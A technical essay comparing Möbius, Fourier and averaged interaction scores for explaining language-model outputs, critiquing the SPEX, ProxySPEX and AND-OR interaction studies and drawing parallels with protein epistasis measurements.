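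Small but nonzero coefficients are a harder problem. In a language model, masking any group of words usually changes the output a little, so few sums would be zero and the search would keep splitting. Dropping branches whose sums fall below a cutoff would stop this, but it could also drop large coefficients, because a large positive and a large negative coefficient in the same branch can nearly cancel.

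## Which interactions an explainer reports, and whether one list is the right one

An explainer must choose which numbers to report even when every coefficient is known exactly. The Fourier and Möbius bases can give the same word coefficients of opposite sign while both represent the outputs correctly, so choosing between them requires knowing what each coefficient measures.

### What each coefficient measures

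The *joint effect* of a set S of inputs, against a fixed background state of all the other inputs, is the alternating sum of the outputs over every choice of which inputs in S to keep.

I(S) is the joint effect of S when everything else is masked, and (−2)^|S| F(S) is the joint effect averaged over all backgrounds. Game theorists call this average the *Banzhaf interaction index*, and Kang and colleagues list it under that name in *SPEX*.

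The next table lists these averages, the Möbius and Fourier coefficients, and the Shapley value for three of the gates from the table for two attention heads. The Shapley value of an input is the average change from adding it, taken over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

| Gate | Möbius: each input, pair | Fourier: each input, pair | Averaged joint effect: each input, pair | Shapley value of each input |
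|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 1 | −1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1, −1 | −1/4, −1/4 | 1/2, −1 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1, −2 | 0, −1/2 | 0, −2 | 0 |

For XOR, the Möbius basis gives each input a main effect of 1, because adding either one to an empty prompt turns the output on. The Fourier basis gives no main effects, because adding an input turns the output on when the other is absent and off when it is present, and these changes average to zero.

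The pair coefficients of AND and OR differ only in sign, and the sign alone doesn't identify the gate. Eight functions of two inputs, including AND, OR and all their versions with negated inputs or outputs, have one mask whose output differs from the other three. In all eight, the averaged effects have size 1/2 for each input and 1 for the pair, and each function has a different combination of signs. A positive pair coefficient fits "both words must be present" as well as "both words must be absent", and the two differ only in the signs of their single-input terms.

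In one *SPEX* case study, on a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues take negative interactions between parts of the dog as a sign of redundancy. In another, GPT-4o mini gives the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. SPEX finds a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" (positive means a push towards the right answer). Kang and colleagues suggest that the model is over-fitted to the original puzzle.

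A negative fourth-order term could come from an AND of the four words that pushes towards the wrong answer, or from an OR in which any one of the words is enough to push towards the right answer. The term alone can't distinguish the two. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gives both occurrences of "trolley" strongly negative scores, which favours the AND, at least for those two words.

Shapley values alone are even less informative. *Learning to Understand* (Kang et al.) gives the formula in Möbius terms, dividing each I(S) equally among the members of S. An AND and an OR of the same inputs therefore get the same scores. In Fourier terms, a parity over an even number of inputs has the same value on the fully masked and the intact prompt, so it adds nothing to any Shapley value. If a model computes only the XOR of two words, both words get a score of zero.

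### Short lists and long interactions

Most explainers report interactions only up to a fixed order, often two, and must somehow handle the larger ones. The table shows the values several scores give for a model that is an AND of three words with weight 1.

| Score | Each word | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Averaged joint effect | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | not reported | not reported |
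| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | not reported |
| Recursive Shapley, order 2 | 1/9 | 2/9 | not reported |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | −1/4 | 1/2 | not reported |

Shapley-Taylor splits each term with more than two words equally among its pairs. Recursive Shapley applies the Shapley value twice, so part of the triple goes to single words. Faith-Banzhaf fits a pairwise approximation by least squares over all masks, then expresses it as a sum of ANDs. It gives each word a negative score, although no word in this model ever lowers the output. The negative scores only correct for the three pair terms, which alone add up to 1.5 on the intact prompt.

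*Distributing Synergy Functions* shows that linearity and a rule for dividing Möbius terms are enough to define the Shapley value, Shapley-Taylor and Recursive Shapley. These scores summarise the same interactions in different ways. A user who sees a score of 1/3 for a pair of words can't tell whether the model has a weak interaction between those two words or a strong one among three words.

### "Her acting never fails to impress"

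Kang and colleagues use this film review for both bases. *Learning to Understand* describes "impress" as positive, "never" and "fails" as negative, and the combination of "never" and "fails" as strongly positive.

The two published scores, +0.98 for the intact review and −0.96 with "never" masked, also determine two sums of the 64 Möbius coefficients. The 32 coefficients for sets without "never" add up to −0.96, and the 32 for sets that include it add up to 1.94. Since the coefficient for "never" alone is negative, the coefficients for the 31 sets that combine it with other words must add up to more than 1.94.

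The seven terms on the SPEX poster describe the same sentence and are labelled as a Fourier approximation. If we code "masked" as 1, which fits that label, we can convert the terms into averaged joint effects and Möbius coefficients without running any model.

| Words | Printed term | Averaged joint effect | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | −0.45 | −0.90 | +0.70 |
| "fails" | −0.61 | −1.22 | −0.68 |
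| "impress" | +0.37 | +0.74 | +3.74 |
| "never", "fails" | +0.70 | +2.80 | −1.08 |
| "never", "impress" | −0.53 | −2.12 | −6.00 |
| "fails", "impress" | none | 0 | −3.88 |
| all three | +0.97 | +7.76 | +7.76 |

(The word "to" has a printed term of −0.01, which is too small to matter.)

The last two columns describe one fitted function, so every difference between them comes from the basis. The pair "never" and "fails" has a positive averaged effect but a negative Möbius coefficient, because its joint effect is −1.08 with "impress" masked and +6.68 with "impress" present, which average to +2.80. In this fit, the double negative reverses the sentiment only when there is a positive word, so the reversal appears in the triple's Möbius coefficient. The pair "fails" and "impress" has no Fourier term but has one of the largest Möbius coefficients.

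In the Möbius terms that Kang and colleagues describe in the earlier paper, "never" is strongly negative and its pair with "fails" is strongly positive. Both signs are reversed in the last column. Both lists are in the Möbius basis, so the basis can't explain the disagreement.

Several other things could explain the difference between the two examples. *SPEX* uses DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and takes a logit as the output. For the earlier example, the text of *Learning to Understand* names a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, but the figure caption cites a different sentiment model. Kang and colleagues note in their conference slides that the function they show differs slightly from the one in the final paper. If the earlier score is confined between −1 and 1, as the two values suggest, the flattening near the ends would add interactions. Finally, the seven terms are a truncated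 fit, and conversion multiplies omitted terms by up to eight at order three.

The poster's label could also be wrong. If we read the seven numbers as AND weights with "kept" coded as 1, their signs match the 2024 description, with "never" and "fails" negative and the pair and "impress" positive. The total still changes from positive to negative when "never" is masked, from 0.44 to −0.25. We can't tell from the numbers alone which reading is correct. Running one classifier on all 64 masks would answer this and give both lists exactly.

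*SPEX* reports that methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores. The seven terms, read as Fourier coefficients, only partly agree with this. Masking either word in the intact review lowers the output, by 1.38 for "never" and 2.12 for "fails", so both look positive, but their Shapley values are −0.25 and −0.57. Whether a word counts as positive therefore depends on which other words are present, even for scores that ignore interactions.

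### Möbius terms as pure interactions

One answer is that the Möbius list is the correct one and the others are summaries of it. *Distributing Synergy Functions* argues for this with axioms. It chooses a baseline that stands for the absence of every input, here the fully masked prompt, and asks for a score for every set of inputs that satisfies four conditions:

- The scores of all non-empty sets add up to the difference between the output on the intact prompt and on the baseline.
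- A set gets zero if it contains an input that never affects the output.
- Adding a function that gives a set zero leaves that set's score unchanged.
- A set gets zero if, with everything outside it at the baseline, changing the inputs inside it has no effect.

The paper proves that only the Möbius coefficients satisfy all four. It calls a function a *pure interaction* of S if it depends on exactly the inputs in S and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline.

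The fourth condition rules out the Fourier basis. Suppose each parity's score is the change in its term between the fully masked and the intact prompt, which is −2F(S) for sets of odd size and zero for sets of even size. These scores add up correctly, are zero for irrelevant inputs and are linear. For an AND of a and b, however, each input scores 1/2 and the pair scores zero. The fourth condition requires a score of zero for a, because a has no effect when b is masked.

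People will accept that condition if they already think interactions should be measured against an empty background, but those who want to know what a word does in ordinary sentences have no reason to. The theorem determines the list once a background is chosen, but it doesn't justify that choice.

The same four conditions give each baseline its own unique list of pure interactions. If the baseline is the intact prompt, the list consists of the coefficients J(S), up to sign.

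*Distributing Synergy Functions* acknowledges that a model may have no baseline that represents absence, and that methods of this kind may then be unsuitable. This is a serious concern for language models, because in a 1,000-word prompt the Möbius coefficient of a pair depends on runs in which at least 998 words are fillers, which is unlike anything in the model's training text. The paper concludes more broadly that users need to settle their goals before choosing a method.

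### Averages over many backgrounds

Biologists face the same choice when they study *epistasis*, the dependence of one mutation's effect on other mutations. *The context-dependence of mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2015) compares two conventions. Biochemists measure joint effects relative to one natural protein, the wild type, which gives Möbius coefficients with "unmutated" as the reference. Evolutionary geneticists average each joint effect over all backgrounds, which gives (−2)^|S| F(S). Poelwijk and colleagues favour the average for learning a system's general structure.

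The example is a small protein domain that binds a short peptide. The mutations G330T and H372A change the domain, and T-2F changes the peptide. Binding energies are in kcal/mol, and a positive effect means weaker binding.

| Mutations | From the wild type | Averaged over backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| G330T | +0.59 | −0.51 |
| H372A | +2.05 | +0.23 |
| T-2F | +2.22 | −0.41 |
| G330T and H372A | −0.70 | +0.13 |
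| G330T and T-2F | −2.33 | −1.50 |
| H372A and T-2F | −3.76 | −2.92 |
| all three | +1.67 | +1.67 |

H372A weakens binding considerably in the wild type but strengthens it by 1.71 when the peptide carries T-2F. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that H372A is not a general determinant of affinity and regard the average of 0.23 as the better description. A large effect measured in one protein may not transfer to a related one, and such experiments are usually meant to find effects that do.

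But the average effect of H372A, 0.23, doesn't describe any of the four backgrounds, where the effects calculated from the measured energies are about +2.0, +1.3, −1.7 and −0.8. A protein engineer who concluded from the average that the mutation does little would be wrong in all four. The average is useful only together with the large pair term of −2.92, which shows that the effect depends on the peptide. XOR's single-input averages, which are exactly zero, are also useful only together with its pair term.

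The average also depends on which backgrounds enter it. Without data on the triple mutant, Poelwijk and colleagues would average over the three remaining backgrounds, which gives +0.56 for H372A instead of +0.23. Adding a fourth mutation could change every average in the table, but it would leave the wild-type column unchanged. In a masking experiment, only the coefficients measured from the intact prompt are stable in this way. The usual Möbius coefficients change when we allow more words to be masked, because their reference state then masks those words too.

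The most serious objection comes from Poelwijk and colleagues themselves, who say that most combinations of mutations probably produce a protein that doesn't work. Averages over all of them are therefore "not meaningful" for learning how natural proteins work. They would rather average over a representative group of working proteins, but say that finding such a group is an open problem. Random masking has the same weakness, since people seldom write text that looks like a prompt with half its words missing.

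### Interactions purified of main effects

A third view comes from functional ANOVA, in which each term averages to zero over any of its own inputs. Analysts achieve this for a pairwise term by *purifying* it, which means moving everything a single input can explain into the main effects. They weight the averages by how often each combination of input values occurs in the data.

If the four input combinations are equally common, the purified pair term of an AND is +1/4 when the two inputs agree and −1/4 when they differ. OR reverses the signs, and XOR reverses them and doubles the size. The three interactions are therefore multiples of one another, and once they are scaled to match, the gates differ only in their main effects and constant terms. With this uniform distribution, the purified pair terms are the same as the Fourier pair terms.

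Real inputs are often correlated, which changes the size of the purified interaction. Suppose two words each appear in half of the texts, and 80% of the texts contain either both words or neither. The purified pair term of an AND is then +0.1 when both or neither word is present and −0.4 when only one is. It accounts for one sixth of the variance of the AND, compared with one third if the words are independent. If the words always occurred together, the interaction would be zero, because either word alone would predict the output perfectly.

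Leaving out an interaction that the data never expose is right for predicting outputs on similar data, because the interaction has no predictive value there. It is the wrong behaviour for finding out what the model computes, since the model still requires both words, as deleting one would show. Two groups could study the same model with different datasets and publish different interactions, even if both purified them correctly.

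Words in a prompt have no natural rate of being missing, so the researcher chooses the masking probability. The data distribution can still determine what replaces the masked words, as in the resampled fillers that Fumagalli and colleagues analysed.

The three lists have different uses. Measuring from the masked prompt shows which words are enough to produce an answer, as denoising does, and measuring from the intact prompt shows which words are necessary for it, as noising does. Averages are useful for predictions over many backgrounds, if those backgrounds resemble the cases of interest. If a paper reports one list as "the interactions" of a model, the reader has to work out what that list measures.

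### Sparsity as evidence of mechanism

The right basis might be the one the model itself uses. If the model's outputs take 20 terms in one basis and 20,000 in another, the short list shows a real regularity in the outputs, because few functions have a short list in any given basis. It is harder to infer that the model works in the first basis, because that is a claim about the process that produces the outputs.

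Both expansions depend only on the value function f, so two networks with the same outputs have the same lists even if they compute those outputs differently. One network could compute the XOR of a and b as a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1), while another could multiply the signs of the two inputs. Both networks have two Fourier terms and three Möbius terms. The Fourier list resembles the steps of the second network but not those of the first, which computes an AND with max(0, a + b − 1).

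The order of a term also doesn't show how many inputs the network combines in a single step. A network can compute the parity of three words by taking the XOR of the first two and then the XOR of the result with the third. The only non-constant Fourier term contains all three words, although no step takes more than two inputs. A long list of terms doesn't imply a complicated mechanism either, since a single threshold unit can compute the majority of eleven inputs, which has more than 1,000 terms in either basis.

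A second difficulty is that much of the measured sparsity comes from the functions being low order, which is true in both bases. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues report that only about 10^(−100) percent of the Fourier coefficients of their fitted functions are nonzero. With 400 inputs, a function using all of the roughly 84 billion terms up to order five would have an even smaller percentage, about 3 × 10^(−108) percent. The percentage is tiny mostly because the total number of coefficients, 2^n, is so large.

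The evidence for sparsity in *Learning to Understand* has the same problem. With about 20 inputs, Kang and colleagues found that a few thousand Möbius terms bring R² close to 1 for three models. Finding the best terms would have taken too long, so they added terms from the smallest sets to the largest, refitting the coefficients each time. For 20 inputs there are 1,351 terms up to order three and 6,196 up to order four. When all terms up to a given order are included, ANDs and parities can represent exactly the same functions, so a refit with parities would give the same R². The experiment is good evidence that these models are close to functions of low order, but it provides no evidence that they compute with ANDs.

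Only cases where the bases differ can provide evidence for one over the other. The clearest evidence would be a large interaction that takes one term in one basis and hundreds in the other, with equal error, the same masks and equally well optimised lists. Even then, the shorter list would describe only the input-output behaviour, and the choice of filler and output scale could explain some of the difference. Methods that mix ANDs and ORs have another problem, because several lists can be equally short.

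Poelwijk and colleagues use sparsity more cautiously, as an assumption that makes it possible to learn from few measurements and that new measurements can prove wrong. They cite evidence that proteins tend to have a small group of strongly coupled amino acids among many weakly coupled ones, so they propose searching for the background-averaged effects that fit the data with the smallest sum of absolute values. They judge a description by whether its effects carry over from one system to another.

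Researchers can test an interaction more directly in language models because they can intervene inside them. If an explainer reports an AND of two words, some place in the network should need information from both. Restoring the activations there should bring the effect back, and corrupting either word's path to it should remove the effect. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on parts of a network when they removed one and then two connections of the same type in GPT-2 small. If the interaction passes, the intervention supports it equally well whether the list in that basis is short or long.

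## What has been measured in models and in biology

Most published counts of interactions in language models come from two groups. A group at Berkeley began with the Möbius basis in 2024 and has since searched mainly in the Fourier basis. Zhang's group in Shanghai extracts AND and OR interactions. The two groups measure different outputs, mask different inputs and define "sparse" differently, as four of their studies show.

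| Study | Output | Inputs | Filler | Basis | What the count means | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Understand* | Logit of the right label or answer; a probability for the tumour model | 15–20 words, sentences or measurements | Unknown-word token, padding token or values drawn from the data | Möbius | Terms that bring R² close to 1 | A few thousand |
| *SPEX* | Logit, or log-probability of the original answer | 8–2,047 words or 8–127 sentences | Unknown-word token | Fourier | Terms that the search finds | 36–370 |
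| *ProxySPEX* | As in *SPEX*, plus a score for matching images to captions | 60–512 words, sentences or image patches | Unknown-word token or blank patch | Fourier | Terms that keep nearly all of the accuracy of a fitted model | About 200 |
| *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* | Log-odds of one next token | 10 words | A fixed "no information" vector | ANDs and ORs | Interactions with a noticeable effect | 50–150 |

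The counts in the last column can't be ranked, because a count of 50 for ten words may be less sparse than a few thousand for twenty.

### Early results with about 20 inputs

In 2024 Kang and colleagues chose three functions with few enough inputs to run under every mask: a set of boosted decision trees that diagnosed breast cancer from 20 measurements, a BERT-type model that scored ten film reviews of 17 to 19 words, and a similar model that answered questions about ten passages of 15 sentences each.

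The few thousand Möbius terms that brought R² close to 1 are one or two percent of the 262,144 coefficients for an 18-word review, and closer to a tenth of the 32,768 for a 15-sentence passage. The terms were added in order of set size, smallest first, so this is stronger evidence that the interactions are low-order than that they are ANDs.

Kang and colleagues also compared their sparse Möbius search with scores for single inputs, using the same number of terms. The interactions gave a much higher R² on the tumour data and the film reviews, but on the reading questions they hardly improved on the best additive fit. Kang and colleagues suggest that the answer to these questions is usually in one sentence. If so, the function is sparse because it is nearly additive, and an additive function is equally sparse in both bases.

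### Longer prompts

*SPEX* extended the measurements to prompts of more than 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT for film reviews and a small version of Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, for the question-answering datasets DROP and HotpotQA. The inputs were words for DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

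The table gives averages over the prompts in each length group. LIME fits one weight per input. The last column shows a least-squares fit with all single inputs and all pairs, written as ANDs. This fit takes too much computation for the longer prompts.

| Data and length | Fourier terms found | R² of *SPEX* | R² of LIME | R² of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
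| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
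| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The perfect score in the first row comes from functions that are hardly sparse. On average, the search kept 37% of the coefficients these short reviews have. It also had a budget of at least 16,128 runs, nearly eight times the number of possible masks for 11 words.

For reviews of 64 to 127 words, 118 terms (roughly one per word) explain 87% of the variance in this model's output, compared with 66% for one weight per word. A modest number of interactions therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variance.

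Further down the table, the number of terms falls as the reviews get longer, more likely because the search misses more small terms than because the model becomes simpler. *SPEX* sorts the coefficients into 768 buckets and can identify one only if it dominates its bucket. Each word matters less in a long review, so more coefficients go undetected. R² also falls, from 0.87 to 0.71, and approximate sparsity at two lengths is comparable only at equal error. These figures don't show whether explaining the remaining 29% of the variance would take 82 more terms or 82,000.

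Some of the missing variance may come from many small effects of single words. With 82 terms, *SPEX* can give a separate effect to at most 82 of more than 1,000 words, so it would leave many of these effects out. Listing them would take as many terms in one basis as in the other.

The HotpotQA rows show another weakness of the search. For 16 to 31 sentences, the fit with all pairs does about as well as *SPEX*, and a fit with all triples does better, at 0.72. Those fits use ANDs, but they do well because they include every low-order term, while the search has to find its terms.

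On DROP, no method reaches an R² above 0.67 at any length. This could be because the output depends on many interactions. It could also be because a typical mask removes half of the words, which may include numbers the model has to add, and the output then varies irregularly.

### Large terms with large subsets

*ProxySPEX* reaches the same R² as *SPEX* with about a tenth of the runs. It fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, computes the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. The bound on the number of Fourier terms grows as T·4^d for T trees of depth d, which is about a million for 1,000 trees of depth five. *ProxySPEX* reports that the 200 largest terms do about as well as the full list, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for photographs with captions.

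Trees work well here because when a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. The *direct subset rate* scores each of the k largest terms by the fraction of the sets formed by removing one of its inputs that are also among the k largest, then averages the scores. For example, {1,3} scores one half if {1} is among the k largest but {3} is not. The rate stayed above 80% in both tasks for every k tested. A looser measure, which requires only one chain of large terms from the empty set up to each term, was close to 100%.

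This nesting could come from the Fourier basis rather than from the models. An AND of five words has 32 Fourier terms of equal size, one for every subset, so a model that computed only a few ANDs would produce the same pattern even if the smaller sets had no separate role. The table gives the direct subset rate for small logic functions, counting only terms with at least two inputs.

| Function of three inputs | Fourier | Möbius, from the masked prompt | Möbius, from the intact prompt |
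|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| OR | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Parity | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| If a then b else c | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Whether interactions are nested therefore depends on both the function and the basis. *ProxySPEX* measured nesting only for Fourier coefficients. Its finding is evidence against the models computing large parities whose subsets have no effect, and is consistent with ANDs and ORs. It doesn't show that a model that responds to a five-word phrase also responds to the phrase's four-word fragments.

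The measure is also inflated for long prompts. A single word has only one smaller set, the empty one, so it scores 100% whenever the constant is among the largest terms. If 70 of the 100 largest terms are single words, the rate is then at least 70%, whatever the interactions score. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs and triples would show how much of the 80% is left to explain.

The trees' success is harder to attribute to the choice of basis, because we can judge a tree by its predictions. A tree picks one input at a time, so it works well only if each input has some effect by itself. Each input of an AND has a small average effect, but the inputs of a parity have none. *ProxySPEX* tested this on an artificial function made of ten parities over five inputs each, and the trees did badly. On the film reviews, they did better than random forests, small neural networks and additive fits.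 This result is fairly good evidence that this model's interactions aren't parities of many words.

We could also compute the direct subset rate from the Möbius coefficients to see whether the smaller sets have effects of their own. Plain ANDs would collapse to one term each, whereas a model with real lower-order effects would keep the subsets. Converting the poster's seven terms for "Her acting never fails to impress" to the Möbius basis gives three words, all three of their pairs and the triple, so a single AND can't explain them. But this is only one sentence, and converting a truncated fit can produce false subsets. A safe test would run every mask on prompts of up to about 20 words.

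### Attention heads and training images

*ProxySPEX* also applies its method to attention heads in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The inputs are the 96 heads of three neighbouring layers, and the output is the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history, measured while keeping each of 5,000 random subsets of the heads. On the remaining 111 questions, accuracy was higher with the heads selected by this method than with those selected by an additive fit. Interactions between heads of the same layer accounted for a much larger share of the squared Fourier coefficients in the last three layers than in the first three.

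The experiment's rescaling step and its use of accuracy can both create such interactions. The experiment sets the output of each removed head to zero, then multiplies the outputs of the layer's remaining heads by the original number of heads divided by the number left. In a layer with two heads, where the first writes 1 and the second writes 0, the rescaled output is 2 with the first head alone, 0 with the second alone and 1 with both. If it is 0 with neither, the pair has a Möbius coefficient of −1, although the heads do not interact. Accuracy averages yes/no results, and the threshold behind each result can turn separate effects into ANDs. Both problems apply to early and late layers alike, so they don't explain the increase with depth, but they make the size of the within-layer interactions hard to interpret.

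In another experiment, *ProxySPEX* treats the 50,000 training images of a classifier as the inputs. A mask marks which half of the images a network was trained on, and the output is the network's margin for the correct label on one test image. *ProxySPEX* fits Fourier terms to data from 300,000 trained networks, then converts the terms to Möbius coefficients to label pairs of training images as synergistic or redundant.

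The Fourier fit comes from networks trained on about half of the images, but after conversion, a pair's Möbius coefficient describes the effect of adding that pair to a network trained on none. In one example, the top "synergistic" pair for a picture of a frog consists of two redundant bird images, and *ProxySPEX* attributes this to strong higher-order interactions involving those images. The pair's average joint effect, which is four times its Fourier coefficient, would have described networks closer to those that were trained.

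### Counts of ANDs and ORs

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, from June 2026, is the broadest of the AND-OR studies, covering 15 open models from BERT-Large to Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. It leaves out larger and closed models because of the cost. For each prompt, it picks ten meaningful words at random and tests all 1,024 ways of masking them.

Ten words have 2,046 possible AND and OR terms besides the constant, so 50 to 150 noticeable terms are between 2% and 7% of the total. But there are only 176 ANDs of up to three words, including the constant, so a list of 150 terms could be a nearly complete low-order expansion. The share of large sets on the list would show whether the sparsity goes beyond that. The method also searches infinitely many exact lists for a short one, so its counts should be lower than those of a fixed basis.

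Zhang's group supports these counts with a theorem. As *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* restates it, a network has few noticeable interactions under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than some number M of inputs.
- The average output rises as the mask keeps more inputs.
- The average output with few inputs kept is not too small. If a mask keeps m′ inputs instead of m, the average gain over the fully masked prompt shrinks by at most a factor of (m′/m)^p, for some fixed p.

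With 100 inputs and M = 5, the first condition alone still allows more than 79 million terms, so most of the restriction comes from the other two. They describe models in which evidence accumulates gradually, and they exclude a parity over all the inputs, because its average output goes up and down as the mask keeps more inputs.

The conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary, and they also exclude some very sparse functions. An AND of two words has only one Möbius term, but it violates the third condition because the average gain with one word kept is exactly zero. In the invented review table, the output is 2 with neither word, −2 on average with one, and 6 with both, so a strong double negative can violate the second condition. Whether typical prompts satisfy all three conditions is an empirical question.

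The theorem also gives no reason to prefer ANDs over parities, since for small M a function that is sparse in one basis is sparse in the other. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* applies the theorem to ANDs and ORs together, but Cheng and colleagues noted that the group's proofs don't cover that combination.

The study's main question is whether different models use the same interactions. It compares two models on one prompt and one next token, chosen so that both models rank it highly. An interaction counts as shared if it appears in both models' lists with the same sign. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions account for 61% to 77% of the score.

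That percentage compares the size of the summed shared effects with the size of the summed other effects, so effects of opposite sign cancel within each sum. If the only shared interaction has an effect of +3 and the others have effects of +5 and −4, the totals are 3 and 1. The shared part then gets 75%, although it makes up only a quarter of the absolute effects. Each prediction has 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 others, so at most a little over a quarter are shared.

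*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* describes the remaining interactions, which cancel out, as noise specific to each model. That may be right, but some of them could come from the extraction, which can give different lists of interactions for the same model. The finding that shared interactions involve fewer words and are stronger on average is less affected by this problem, because weak interactions are the most likely to change between runs.

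### Both bases on the same function

None of these language-model studies reports how many terms each basis needs to fit the same outputs to the same error with the same masks. *SPEX* (Kang et al.) comes closest, reporting that parities typically gave a higher R² than ANDs, but it gives no figures.

The remark is hard to interpret. Without a penalty, regressions on all parities and on all ANDs up to the same order would make identical predictions, given enough masks to determine the fit, so any difference must come from the penalty. Kang and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty for the parities, which sets many coefficients to zero. Their published AND baseline, Faith-Banzhaf, used a ridge penalty, which shrinks all the coefficients without setting any to zero. If the remark refers to that baseline, it compares two penalties as well as two bases.

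The clearest published numerical comparison is by Wendler and colleagues, who tested functions that aren't neural networks. On the water network, the Möbius basis with "absent" coded as 1 needed far fewer terms than the Fourier basis for an exact fit, though a few Fourier terms gave a close approximation. For the regional bidders, the same Möbius basis needed about half as many terms as the Fourier basis for an exact fit.

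For language models, the experiment would take little computation. The outputs for the 17- to 19-word reviews of 2024 cover every mask, and converting a full table of 262,144 outputs to either basis takes fewer than five million additions or subtractions. Finding the best short list of ANDs requires a search, so a fair report would have to state how thorough that search was. The experiment would also have to include both reference states, because the effects of redundant words are sparser when the intact prompt is the reference.

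### Proteins with every combination measured

Biologists can sometimes measure a whole function by making every combination of a few mutations. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan analysed three mutations in 2015, which give eight variants, few enough to find the best short list of terms in each basis by hand. In the table, the Möbius basis uses the unmutated protein as its reference. Each list also includes a constant, and R² weights the eight variants equally.

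| Terms besides the constant | R² with parities | R² with ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Best three | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Four | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| All singles and pairs (six) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All seven | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four parities are the best four. The four ANDs are H372A, T-2F and the two pairs that combine T-2F with another mutation. So parities do clearly better with three terms, while ANDs do as well or slightly better with four. With interactions of at most three inputs, neither basis could have done much better than the other.

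The row with all singles and pairs shows why people can disagree about whether such a protein is simple, even when they have the same data. Pairwise terms explain 95% of the variance. If we drop the triple term and refit the others, the prediction for each variant is off by only 0.21 kcal/mol. If we instead measure every effect from the unmutated protein and drop the triple term without refitting, the prediction for the triple mutant is off by 1.67 kcal/mol, which is larger than the effect of G330T alone.

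Larger data sets have led to the same disagreement. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations that separate two fluorescent proteins. They found many high-order interactions, but a small share of the possible terms was enough to describe the data. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, reanalysed 20 data sets with effects averaged over all sequences. Single effects and pairs, together with a curve that accounts for the limited range of the measurements, explained a median of 96% of the variance and more than 92% in every data set. They argue that earlier studies overestimated high-order interactions, partly because measuring effects relative to a single reference protein turns noise into apparent interactions.

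Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) disputed this in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They show that the averaged method is equivalent to least-squares fitting from a reference protein, the approach many of the original studies had used. In their view, the two sides fit the same function but disagree about how to interpret its parameters.

When each mutation is either present or absent, a function has the same degree in both bases, so least-squares fits up to order two must make the same predictions whichever reference they use. The complaint about noise doesn't apply to a regression that uses all the data, but it is still correct for studies that calculate each coefficient directly from a handful of measurements, because the noise in an alternating sum grows with order.

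Fitting a curve to account for the output's limited range matters at least as much as the choice of basis. The curve changes the scale on which interactions are measured, just as reading a logit instead of a probability does. Two analyses that use the same basis can therefore find different numbers of interactions if only one of them fits a curve.

The 96% is also an average that weights all the measured sequences equally. A pairwise fit can reach it and still be wrong about the few sequences that work unusually well, which are often the ones a protein engineer wants.
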